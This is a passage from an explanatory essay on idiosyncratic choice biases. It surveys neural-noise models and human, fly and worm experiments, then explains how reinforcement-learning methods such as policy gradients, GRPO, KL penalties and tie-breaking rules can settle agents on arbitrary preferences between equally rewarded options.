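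Both kinds of noise shrink with the square root of *N* only if neurons vary more or less independently. Suppose the spike counts of any two neurons in the same group had a correlation of 0.01 from trial to trial, while the two groups remained independent of each other. With 100,000 neurons per group, this correlation would make the fast noise in each group's total about 32 times as large. If the network still took the same time to decide, a typical biased network would choose its favoured side on only 51% of trials. Fluctuations shared by both groups would not have this effect, because they cancel when the network compares the groups.

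Correlations in the frozen noise have the opposite effect. If every neuron in the "up" group fired 0.6% more than its counterparts, the difference would not average out in a larger network. With 20 million neurons, the answer would be "up" almost every time. When the two kinds of noise scale differently with network size, one eventually dominates, and choices become either unbiased or completely predictable.

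Lebovich and colleagues argue that the cortex avoids both outcomes. In the balanced state of their recurrent network, correlations between spike counts are very weak and the average rates of different neurons are uncorrelated. They add that people's biases are mostly partial, as one would expect if the two kinds of noise scale alike. Slower fluctuations, such as those lasting minutes, would not change the result as long as they also shrink with the square root of *N*. But partial biases could arise in other ways, and nobody measured correlations in the participants' brains.

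Lebovich and colleagues allow one exception to the inevitability of these preferences, which is active suppression. In the Poisson model, this would take only a very small adjustment. A network of 200,000 neurons that chooses "up" on 85% of trials would choose "up" and "down" equally often if every neuron in the "down" group fired 0.6% more.

The model's sensitivity to small differences also weakens the case that random wiring is the actual cause of people's biases. If a 0.6% difference is enough to produce a bias, it could just as well come from a habit of clicking at the bottom of the screen, a slightly uneven posture or years of small rewards. The model shows that random wiring would be sufficient without these other causes, but it also makes it plausible that they contribute.

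### What recordings from brains add

Recordings give good support to the individual ingredients of the models. In mice choosing whether to lick left or right, *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* reports neurons favouring each side in a region of the frontal cortex and in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. While the animal waited to respond, the two kinds were mixed in roughly equal numbers, and their activity had a push-pull pattern. This is close to the arrangement the models assume, but when the response began, the superior colliculus as a whole favoured licks towards the opposite side of the body.

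There is also evidence that activity unrelated to the options can tip a close decision. *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum* (Maoz, Rutishauser and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that chose between a small amount of juice soon and a larger amount later. The positions and delays changed unpredictably, so the monkeys could not weigh the options before seeing them. In the 1.5 seconds before the options appeared, the firing of 29 of 105 prefrontal neurons predicted whether the monkey would go left or right, compared with about five expected by chance.

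The prediction worked best when the monkey valued the two options about equally. On those trials, the 29 neurons closed an average of 16% of the gap between chance and perfect prediction. They closed 3% when one option was somewhat better, which is still more than chance would explain, and about 1% when it was much better, which chance could explain. The 16% is probably too high, because Maoz and colleagues selected the neurons for how well they predicted choices on those same trials. But the prefrontal neurons as a whole also predicted better than chance, so selection cannot explain the entire effect.

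These findings fit the general idea that small internal differences matter most at a near-tie. They don't bear directly on frozen noise, because the activity that Maoz and colleagues studied changed from one trial to the next. Their method also made a stable preference harder to find, because they excluded neurons recorded while a monkey was choosing one side on more than three-quarters of the trials and adjusted the chance level for milder preferences. They describe their results as correlations and don't show that the early activity caused the choices.

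*Same lesson, varied choices by frontal cortex* (Atilgan and Kwan, 2019) discusses a rat experiment that bears more directly on differences between individuals. Kurikawa and colleagues (2018) trained rats to lick left for a low tone and right for a high one, then played five unfamiliar tones of intermediate pitch. Some rats adjusted their mix of left and right licks to the pitch, while others chose one side most of the time whatever the tone. All of them had learned the original task, so the training had not determined how they would respond to the intermediate tones.

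Kurikawa and colleagues reproduced this variety in a model. They connected spiking neurons at random and let rewards change only the connections leading to the output. Many networks with different random connections learned the two original tones well but differed in how they responded to the new ones. To find out why, the researchers slightly disturbed each network's activity as the tone began. In some networks the activity soon spread out along different paths, and in others it stayed close to its original path. Networks whose activity was easier to divert were also more sensitive to the unfamiliar tones.

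The researchers could not nudge the rats' neurons so precisely, so they measured how much activity in the medial frontal cortex varied from trial to trial. Rats with more variable activity tended to be more sensitive to the new tones, and those with steadier activity more one-sided. This resembles the ratio in the Poisson model, where less fast noise means a stronger preference. But Kurikawa and colleagues were explaining how strongly a rat's choices depended on the tone, not why a given rat favoured the left. They also traced the steadiness to earlier learning, so the experiment is poor evidence that wiring, rather than experience, explains the preference. Atilgan and Kwan point out that the study used few animals and only several dozen simulated networks, and that motivation or arousal might produce similar differences between rats.

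Atilgan and Kwan also mention the stomatogastric ganglion, a circuit of about thirty neurons. Researchers have estimated that hundreds of thousands of different settings of its connections and neurons would generate the same output. Two circuits can therefore do the same job equally well but differ in structure, and the difference may show only in a situation that the job never included, such as an impossible trial.

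The nearest evidence in humans concerns decision criteria. *Criterion-selective neurons in the human medial frontal cortex track decision thresholds* (Layher, Skelin and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of single neurons in people making memory-based decisions. The activity of some neurons followed the criterion, the minimum strength a memory must have before a person calls something familiar. Someone with a lower criterion will say "familiar" more often, so these neurons may be involved in some choice biases. Their activity does not show whether a person's criterion comes from random wiring, past experience or the demands of the task.

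Nobody has directly observed the proposed cause in a human brain, and judging by the model, it would be hard to detect. In a network of 200,000 neurons, the average rates of the two groups would differ by only about 0.012 spikes per second. Comparing 100 neurons from each group would give a sampling error of about 0.39 spikes per second, roughly thirty times as large. Even with a perfect recording of those neurons, an experimenter could tell almost nothing about which answer the person favours. To explain the bias, the difference would also have to last as long as the bias does, even though the connections between neurons change over time.

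The wiring account therefore rests on its assumptions about cortical neurons, on the simulations, and on the partial match with reaction times. Lebovich did this work at the Hebrew University. In 2025, the abstract of a talk from the same university, *On Idiosyncratic Biases in Decision-Making*, in the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar, still presented the wiring account as one of two competing hypotheses. The other was that the biases come from each individual's past experience of actions and their results.

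## Are the biases just the trace of an unrecorded past?

The history account has one clear advantage over the wiring account, which is that nobody doubts its causes exist. An adult who judges whether a bar crosses a line above or below its midpoint has already made countless choices, many of them followed by a reward or a disappointment. They also have their own posture, eyes and way of using a computer.

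*Stability and robustness of idiosyncratic choice bias* (Lebovich, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example. Someone who clicks icons at the bottom of the screen all day may come to favour a "down" button, while someone whose icons are at the top may favour "up". An experimenter who didn't know how their screens were laid out would see two strong preferences with no apparent reason. Anatomy, such as a slight asymmetry in the eyes, could have the same effect.

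A first choice made by chance can become a habitual preference if repeating an action makes it more attractive. Gierig, summarising experiments by Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, writes that the price or quality of an alternative matters much less once a choice has become a repeated action.

No experimenter can check a participant's whole life for experiences that might have caused a bias, or tell which ones matter for judging lines. Lebovich and colleagues therefore tested whether a bias that an experimenter creates with rewards lasts about as long as people's existing biases, as it should if those biases come from past rewards.

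### The same people, 22 months later

The first of their two studies measured how long existing biases last. Its 183 participants did the line task online in two sessions, each with 40 impossible trials, and never learned whether an individual answer was correct. In the first session, 69% had a significant bias, 39% towards "up" and 30% towards "down". This is more than the 48% in the earlier line test, as one would expect from a test twice as long. The average share of "up" answers was 53%, not significantly different from half.

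Each participant returned after one of six delays. A further group of 29, who had all done their first two sessions within about a week, came back for a third session 22 months after the second. The correlations compare each person's share of "up" answers on impossible trials in two sessions.

| Time between sessions | People | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 hours | 29 | 0.81 | 0.63–0.91 |
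| 1 day | 32 | 0.76 | 0.59–0.89 |
| 1 week | 27 | 0.82 | 0.64–0.91 |
| 1 month | 33 | 0.84 | 0.71–0.92 |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.73 | 0.51–0.86 |
| 8 months | 32 | 0.93 | 0.86–0.96 |
| 22 months | 29 | 0.67 | 0.40–0.83 |

Unlike the score Treviño and colleagues used, these correlations depend on which side a person favours, so a high value means that people who leaned towards "up" still did so later.

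The groups are small, and the highest correlation, at eight months, is probably partly due to luck. Because 40 trials measure a bias imprecisely, even a perfectly stable bias would give a correlation of only about 0.94, if biases varied between people as much as they did in the earlier line test. Most of the correlations are lower than this, including the one after an hour or two. Part of a person's bias may therefore vary from one session to the next, but whatever remains after the first hour seems to last for months.

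Lebovich and colleagues fitted an exponential decay to the correlations and estimated a time constant of 170 months, or about 14 years. The confidence interval runs from 42 months to more than a million, so the data are consistent with both a very slow decline and none at all.

### Teaching people a bias

The second study had 136 new participants and three sessions. In the first session, the experimenters measured each person's existing bias without giving feedback. They then ranked everyone by this bias, divided the list into consecutive sets of four, and randomly assigned one member of each set to each of four groups. The groups therefore began with nearly the same mix of biases.

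In the second session, a day later, a happy or sad face followed every answer. The faces were accurate on the 200 line trials that had a right answer. On the 40 impossible trials, "up" counted as correct 95% of the time for two of the groups, and "down" did for the other two. People gradually shifted towards the rewarded answer, and the shift extended to trials where the bar was off-centre.

The third session again had no feedback. Half of the participants did it a day later, and their induced bias had hardly changed. The other half did it after a month. By then their average share of answers in the rewarded direction had fallen by ten percentage points, and all 20 participants whose bias had changed significantly had moved away from the rewarded side. About 41% of the induced bias remained, which corresponds to a time constant of 1.1 months. At that rate, 1% would remain after five months.

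People's biases in the third session also resembled their original ones more closely after a month than after a day. The feedback seems to have temporarily added to a lasting preference rather than replaced it. The statistical support is modest (*p* = 0.04), but the result agrees with what Treviño and colleagues saw in mice trained against their side preference.

The 170-month time constant describes a correlation across people, while the 1.1-month one describes an average shift. If everyone's bias shrank by the same proportion, people would keep their order and the correlation could stay high for a while. If existing biases faded as fast as the induced one, the correlation with 40 trials per session would still be about 0.78 after one month, close to the 0.84 that Lebovich and colleagues found. But it would drop to about 0.2 after three months and to practically zero after eight, where they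 found 0.73 and 0.93. The evidence that existing biases fade more slowly than the induced one therefore comes from the three-month and eight-month correlations.

Lebovich and colleagues interleaved the line trials with a second task, in which people judged whether the left or right circle was larger. In this task too, individual biases lasted for months and the effect of feedback faded.

### A habit that never stops

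Lebovich and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of bias have different mechanisms, but they caution that they gave adults only a single session of biased feedback. More sessions, or rewards at an earlier age, might have a longer-lasting effect. The induced bias might also fade at several speeds at once, quickly at first and then so slowly that some of it lasts for years, which one month of observation could not reveal.

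The happy and sad faces stopped after one session, but a person with a taskbar at the bottom of the screen keeps clicking there throughout the 22 months between tests. The second study measured how fast a bias fades once its cause has gone, but many of the likely causes in a person's life never go away. A habit renewed by daily life would look just as stable as fixed wiring, and it would also return after a day of contrary feedback. Lebovich and colleagues accept that they cannot exclude habits from before the experiment. Their results do make it unlikely that the biases are left over from a few chance rewards, received some time ago and never repeated.

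Anatomy could also produce a stable bias, but Lebovich and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that it plays a minor part. First, people had comparable biases when they dragged dots, a task with nothing ambiguous to see. Second, turning preferences in fruit flies do not correlate with bodily asymmetries such as unequal leg lengths. Third, an asymmetry much smaller than the displacements a person can detect would have no effect, and a much larger one would produce the same answer every time, so only a narrow range of asymmetries could give the partial biases that most people have. The third argument is weaker than the others, because a visual system may gain little from precision much finer than its own distortions. If so, asymmetries in the right range would be common.

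The studies also cannot separate a bias in seeing from a bias in acting. Participants answered by moving a cursor up or down to an arrow, so someone could favour "up" because the upper segment looks longer or because the upward movement is easier. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* describes a way to tell these apart. People did the same task under two sets of instructions, which paired each perception with a different answer. A bias in seeing leads to different answers under the two instructions, while a bias in deciding favours the same answer under both. Of 32 participants, 30 had a bias in seeing and 15 had a bias in deciding. Many people evidently have both, and either could come from wiring or from experience.

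### Flies with the same genes and the same upbringing

Researchers can come close to giving two fruit flies the same genes and the same upbringing, which nobody can do with two people. For *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015) built equipment to track hundreds of flies at once as they explored. Flies with identical genes, raised in essentially identical conditions, still differed in whether they tended to turn left or right. Individual flies, which live two or three months, kept their preference for at least a month and did not pass it on to their offspring.

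The same laboratory later pooled its records of flies walking in Y-shaped mazes, where a fly turns left or right every time it crosses the centre. De Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies*, found that 49.6% of turns were to the right, averaged over flies, which is a real shared bias but so small that only a sample this large could reveal it. The individual biases were far larger. Among flies of a single genetic line, the standard deviation in the share of right turns was typically between 10 and 20 percentage points, compared with the roughly 2.4 points expected from chance alone at an average of 435 turns per fly.

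Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, studied genetically identical flies that differed in which of two unpleasant smells they avoided more. Their experiments rule out genetic differences and any differences in upbringing that the experimenters knew about, but not chance events while the brain was growing or differences too small for anyone to have recorded. The researchers write that the ultimate source of the variation "remains a mystery" and suggest that it could be anything from the random motion of molecules to the exact level of food in a vial. A sceptic could call the food level an unrecorded past, and the experiments cannot rule that out.

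Evidence from the brain narrows the possible explanations. Churgin and colleagues found that a fly's preference correlated with the amount of a particular protein at the connections between its smell receptors and the neurons they signal to. eLife's reviewers counted the strength of the correlations among the study's weaknesses.

A clearer case comes from flies walking back and forth between two identical black stripes that they cannot reach. Some flies keep to a narrow path and others wander, and each fly's habit is stable over days and not inherited. Visual neurons called dorsal cluster neurons help steer the fly. As these neurons grow, a partly random process determines which of two regions each one connects to, so the left and right sides of the brain rarely match. In 103 flies, those with more lopsided wiring walked straighter, with a correlation of −0.67 between the asymmetry and the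 width of the path. When experimenters silenced the neurons, the correlation disappeared. Chance in development can therefore give an animal a lasting habit, although the habit here is how straight the fly walks, not which of two equal options it takes.

The problem extends beyond flies. *Handedness of a Motor Program in C. elegans Is Independent of Left-Right Body Asymmetry* reports that most genetically uniform male worms favour the right when turning during mating, but some favour the left or use both sides. A worm apparently keeps its preference throughout adulthood, and the process that makes its body asymmetrical does not determine that preference.

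*Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* reports that male flies raised with spiders differed more from one another in their turning preferences than those raised without them, though both groups turned left and right equally often on average. Knowing that a fly had grown up with spiders would therefore help predict that it had a strong preference, but not whether it preferred left or right.

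### What learning adds

The best recent evidence for the history account also comes from flies. In *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026) placed flies from 90 genetic lines in Y-shaped mazes with coloured floors. Half received a mild shock whenever they were on green, and the other half were never shocked. Flies from the same line were genetically identical, grew up under the same conditions and took the test at the same time.

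Flies that could learn from the shocks became better at avoiding green, and the pattern of differences between individuals also changed. Simulated flies reproduced the changes in this pattern only when they could learn. The changes arose partly from where each fly happened to be when the test began. A fly on green received a shock in the first second, while a fly on blue received one only after its first wrong turn. In flies that learned, this chance difference kept affecting many later choices, but in flies that received no shocks, the effect of starting position soon vanished.

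This trivial event, which no ordinary experimenter would record, sends identical animals along different paths. But the test lasted only 20 minutes. In simulations by Manna and colleagues, learning during the test contributed much less to variation than genes or the differences that flies already had when they arrived. A simulation without those earlier differences failed to reproduce the real flies' behavior at all. Hassan (2026), in *How experience shapes individuality*, concludes that inborn variation and learning affect each other, since a fly's initial bias influences what it goes on to learn. He lists the persistence of these learned differences as an open question, and it is the most important one for a bias that lasts nearly two years.

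If Hassan is right, wiring and history may be parts of the same explanation. Random wiring could bias a person's first few choices, and years of repetition could then turn a weak preference into a strong one.

### The last answer and the best answer

A person's history includes the trial they have just finished. Of the participants Urai and colleagues studied, 95 mainly repeated their last answer, 30 mainly switched, and the other 68 also took into account whether it had been right. In *Belief updating in decision-variable space*, 58 people sorted rings by size. Their answers were biased towards their previous answer and away from the size of the previous ring.

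These effects don't consistently favour one answer, so they can't explain a lasting preference. Someone who repeats their last answer 60% of the time, whichever answer it was, will produce longer runs of both "up" and "down". In a test of 20 trials, this would raise the standard deviation of the measured bias from 0.22 to about 0.27, far below the 0.55 in the earlier line test. It also wouldn't make the runs favour the same side eight months later. Only a habit that builds up over years, such as the taskbar habit, could do that.

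Some of the bias may not be accidental. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev has found that part of people's response bias varies with their own internal noise, in the direction that would make their answers more accurate. Imagine a person whose internal evidence averages −1 when the right answer is "down" and +1 when it is "up". If the evidence is equally variable in both cases, the best policy is to answer "up" whenever it is above zero. But if the standard deviation is 2 for "up" and 1 for "down", the best dividing line moves to about 0.24. The person should then be slightly reluctant to answer "up", because evidence between 0 and 0.24 is more likely to come from "down".

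An experimenter who measured only the answers would see an unexplained preference, even though the person was making good use of imperfect senses. This explanation accounts for only part of the bias, and it cannot explain the order in which people drag two dots, where neither order is more accurate. It also doesn't explain why one person's evidence for "up" is noisier, which could again be due to wiring or experience.

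### A bias that outlasts its synapses

The stability of the biases, which counts against explaining them by old rewards, is also hard to reconcile with the wiring account. If random connections between neurons produce a bias, the bias should change when the connections do, and in parts of the mouse cortex they change fast. Most excitatory connections end on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions that researchers can watch under a microscope for weeks. Lebovich and colleagues point out that most of the spines on the main type of excitatory neuron in the mouse auditory cortex disappear within three weeks and are replaced by new ones. Most of the spines that remain at least double or halve in size.

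In the simplest version of the wiring account, the imbalance between two groups of neurons is the sum of many small random contributions. If new random connections replace some of the old ones, the correlation between the old and new imbalances equals the share of the variance that the surviving connections supply. If half of the connections were replaced every three weeks, with all of them equally likely to be replaced, less than a tenth of a percent of the original ones would remain after eight months, and a person's bias would be almost unrelated to the earlier one. The measured correlation over eight months was 0.93. After 22 months it was 0.67, against a ceiling of about 0.94, which still suggests that roughly 70% of the variance comes from something that lasts.

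Lebovich and colleagues acknowledge that such rapid turnover would make biases unstable within weeks, but note that some spines last for months in another region, the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They predict that the connections behind choice biases must be stable because the biases themselves last. For now, this prediction rests on the behaviour it is supposed to explain, since nobody has tracked the connections in a human decision circuit. The biases could also persist because of something else, such as properties of the neurons themselves.

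This difficulty does little to support the history account, because a habit formed years ago must also be stored somewhere, and most neuroscientists would look for it in the same synapses. Only a cause outside the brain, such as a difference between the two eyes or a row of icons that someone clicks every day, could maintain a bias while the connections formed and disappeared.

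## How does training settle a choice that the reward leaves open?

An engineer who kept the right files could rerun an agent's training and watch a preference appear, whereas nobody can replay a person's life to find out why they answer "up". The preference can come from the agent's own early choices, from an older model that already had it, from a line of code that breaks ties, or from training on other situations. These sources can combine, and they differ in whether another run of the same training recipe would produce the same preference.

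### Early choices

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for each. A policy gradient is a training rule that makes rewarded actions more probable. After every action, it changes each of the network's scores by

step size × reward × slope,

where the slope is how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with that score.

Suppose an agent can do A or B, both earn a reward of 1, and the step size is 0.5. Let *p* be the probability of A. If the agent does A, the rule raises A's score by 0.5 × (1 − *p*) and lowers B's score by the same amount, so the preference gap grows by 1 − *p*. If the agent does B, the gap falls by *p*.

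| Choices so far | Preference gap | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| A, A | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| A, A, A | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| A, B | −0.12 | 0.47 |

The first choice is a coin toss, but it raises the chance of making the same choice again to 62%.

On average, however, the gap doesn't change. It grows by 1 − *p* with probability *p* and falls by *p* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected change is *p*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)*p* = 0. A single run still wanders away from an even policy, and its steps get smaller as it does. Their typical size (the root mean square) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 for an even policy and 0.1 when *p* is 0.99. When *p* is 0.99, 99 choices in 100 each add only 0.01 to the gap. The other choice subtracts 0.99, but the agent still chooses A 97% of the time afterward. A run that strongly favors one action therefore tends to keep favoring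 it for a long time.

In the Pólya urn, a standard model in probability, early luck also becomes a lasting preference. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes a version in which someone draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a red first draw raises the share of red from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4. The expected share after the next draw always equals the current share, but each urn settles at its own final share, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An urn whose first draw is red has a 3/4 chance of ending up mostly red. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw moves the share by less than a percentage point.

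The urn settles because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. Later choices aren't diluted in the policy gradient, whose steps shrink only while the policy strongly favours one action. After 100 choices of A in a row, the agent still has about a 1 in 100 chance of choosing B, and after 1,000 in a row, about 1 in 1,000. This chance falls too slowly to rule B out for good. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) calls the speed of this fall the "committal rate", and gives this kind of policy gradient a rate of 1. With unlimited training, the agent would eventually switch to favouring B, and later back to A. The action it favours in use therefore depends partly on when its developers stopped training.

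Other training rules can lock an agent into one choice permanently. The natural policy gradient divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, so the updates don't shrink towards zero as the agent repeats one action. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this rule in *Beyond variance reduction*, using two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. They added 1 to both rewards before each update, so that choosing either action made it more likely to be chosen again. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes. The agent settled on the action that earned nothing in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Early luck can therefore determine which action an agent settles on even when the rewards differ.

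### Subtracting the common reward

Most training programs subtract a baseline from the reward before they update the scores. If the baseline in the two-action example is 1, each action's adjusted reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the scores never change and an even policy stays even. The rewards are equal with or without the baseline, so the wandering comes from the algorithm.

A program usually has to learn its baseline, which lets early choices shift its preference. Suppose the baseline starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward after each action. The first action's update then has a weight of 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.81, and so on, until the updates are negligible. By then, the gap is typically about 1 away from zero in either direction, which corresponds to a preference of 73 to 27. This version is closer to the urn, because early choices set the preference and later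 ones barely change it.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models to reason, needs no learned baseline. For each question, the program samples a group of answers. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

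That requires the rewards to be equal every time, and many rewards are equal only on average. If a noisy grader gives one answer 0.9 and an equally good one 0.8, GRPO will favour the first until other samples happen to reverse the preference. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse the extreme case, a grader whose marks carry no information about quality. On average, the policy then moves in no particular direction, but it still fluctuates randomly. Rad and colleagues compare these fluctuations to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves them.

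### Wrong answers bring the effect back

Group averaging also doesn't stop training from favoring one of two equally good answers while the agent still gives wrong ones. Suppose a language model gives answer A 40% of the time, answer B 30% of the time, and a wrong answer the remaining 30%, where A and B are both correct. The average reward is 0.7, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.3 (before any division by the standard deviation). Training strengthens both, but it strengthens A more because the model gives A more often.

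Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the rate for an idealised policy gradient without sampling noise. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of an outcome and *a*ᵢ its advantage, then

d/d*t* ln(*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ.

For A and B, this is 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.03 per unit of training time. It stays positive as long as A is ahead and the agent still gives some wrong answers. The leading answer therefore tends to extend its lead, unlike in the earlier example, where the expected change in the gap was zero.

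Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, even when the rewards are equal. Their formula supports this only while the agent still produces some worse outcomes, because the advantages are all zero when every outcome earns the same reward. The effect therefore weakens as worse outcomes become rarer. For instance, a model that answers correctly 99% of the time gets all eight answers in a group right 92% of the time, and those groups contribute nothing to the collapse.

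This fading effect can still decide which output comes to dominate. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, used GRPO to train a very simple policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, so they could read off every probability exactly. When the three correct outputs started equally likely, one came to dominate in each of the five runs. One output won three times and the other two won once each. When their shares started at 41%, 32% and 27%, the one that started at 41% won all five runs.

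The starting policy thus determined what kind of preference emerged, even though the training rule and rewards were identical. When the policy started exactly even, sampling noise determined which option each run came to prefer, so the biases were idiosyncratic. When one option had a modest head start, all runs developed the same preference, which made the bias a shared one.

Rad and colleagues describe the second case as natural selection. In their idealised model of GRPO, a correct answer's share of all correct answers grows if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares. With shares of 60% and 40%, that sum is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the first share grows and the second shrinks. With endless training and no sampling noise, the answer that started with the larger share becomes the only correct answer the model gives.

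As an answer becomes less likely, it also becomes harder to recover. Lochab and colleagues point out that the program cannot reinforce an answer it never samples. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples. In the other groups, its probability tends to fall as the program reinforces other answers.

### Preferences from an earlier model

In a language model, some answers usually have a head start because the model learns to predict text before anyone rewards its answers. Developers often add a KL penalty to the reward to keep the model from changing too much. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The goal of training is then to maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets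 the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is

π*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*) / β),

where π_ref(*y*) is the reference policy's probability of answer *y* and *R*(*y*) is its reward. For two answers, the constant of proportionality cancels, and the formula becomes a sum of preference gaps:

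new gap = old gap + (*R*_A − *R*_B) / β.

If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero, so a model that preferred A by 60 to 40 before training still does afterwards, whatever the strength of the penalty. If A's reward is 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, the second term is 2, and the preference becomes about 92 to 8. If B's reward is 0.1 higher instead, the preference reverses to about 17 to 83.

The formula also shows how close two rewards must be for the old preference to matter. A preference of 60 to 40 for A is a gap of 0.41. With β at 0.05, B would have to earn 0.02 more than A to cancel it. If B's advantage is smaller, A remains more likely even though B earns more. A weaker penalty reduces the advantage B needs, to 0.0004 when β is 0.001.

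But a weak penalty also magnifies trivial differences. At a β of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000. If the reward comes from another model trained on human ratings, a difference that small may be only an estimation error. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings define a best policy that concentrates on one kind of answer, so an algorithm that loses diversity may be optimizing its objective correctly. They also note that when two answers have equal rewards, lowering β does not make the rarer one more likely relative to the other.

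Runs that start from the same reference policy, with the same rewards and the same β, have the same best policy. If training gets close to it, the runs will agree. Their shared preference will then look like a considered judgement, though it may simply have come from the reference policy. The formula doesn't explain why the reference policy preferred A. Perhaps A was more common in the text it learned from, or the preference arose by chance in an earlier stage of training.

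Measurements of diversity can show whether training did more than preserve an earlier preference. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) used problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour. They measured the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. For two solutions with shares of 60% and 40%, this is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. The KL formula leaves this probability unchanged because it preserves the ratios between equally rewarded answers.

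D'Aliberti and colleagues trained a model with three billion weights, using three training methods on five kinds of problem, and the measure fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. Training therefore made the model more lopsided than inheritance alone would have. D'Aliberti and colleagues give the obvious explanation, self-reinforcement, but the measurements don't separate it from the influence of training on other problems.

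They also gave 128 graph problems to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, and collected eight answers to each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the model produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. A very capable model can therefore concentrate heavily on one of several equally good answers, but this test doesn't identify which stage of training was responsible.

A KL penalty can restrain self-reinforcement by pulling the policy back towards the reference policy. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), diversity declines continuously without the penalty, while the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. However, the penalty preserves the reference policy's mixture of answers, including any arbitrary preference in it.

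### The lowest-numbered action

Some preferences come from a programmer's convention. When two actions have exactly the same value, the program still has to return one, and it commonly returns the lowest-numbered action. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the same convention in a theoretical setting in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They number all the possible policies and define the agent's choice among equally good ones as the policy with the smallest index.

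Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a tie-breaking rule can affect which option an agent learns to prefer. Their agent received three rewards and valued a result at twice the first reward minus the product of the other two. One route through a small decision problem gave rewards of (7, −1, −5) and another gave (7, −5, −1), so both had a value of 14 − 5 = 9. The agent learned for 500 episodes, and the experimenters repeated the training 100 times for each combination of settings. When ties went to the lower-numbered action, agents that found one of the two best routes clearly favoured the first, but they favoured the second when the experimenters reversed the rule.

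Vamplew and colleagues introduced the fixed rules to solve a problem with random tie-breaking. The agent stored average rewards, so when it chose randomly between the two best routes, it averaged them to (7, −3, −3), which has a value of only 14 − 9 = 5. It then often settled on a third route with a value of 7. The lower-number rule prevented this mistake in 1,493 trials, almost 30% of the total, and the higher-number rule in 1,385. So breaking every tie randomly, the simplest way to avoid an arbitrary preference, can make an agent worse at its task. This particular problem doesn't arise with a single reward, because equally good actions then have the same average.

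Exact ties are common in small programs that store a value for each action and start all the values at the same number. They are much rarer in neural networks, where the scores for different actions almost always differ at least slightly. In a network, a tie-breaking rule matters mainly when the program rounds the scores or treats scores within a set margin as equal. A preference that comes from such a rule will be the same in every run unless someone renumbers the actions.

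### Spillover from other situations

An agent can also acquire a preference in a situation that it never met in training. A network uses many of the same weights in different situations, so an update in one can change its scores in another. Suppose a delivery robot often earns more by keeping left in corridors. Training may raise the score for "left" generally, including at an obstacle where both directions are equally good. A gap of 0.4 between the scores for left and right would make the robot go left 60% of the time. A baseline at the obstacle would not prevent this, because the updates come from the corridors.

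*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains how such a common preference can arise when most situations don't share one at the start. Ding's model answers many problems, each with two possible answers, and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own three attempts. Nobody tells it which answer is correct, so it can earn the full reward with either. At first, the model leans towards one answer on half of the problems and towards the other on the rest.

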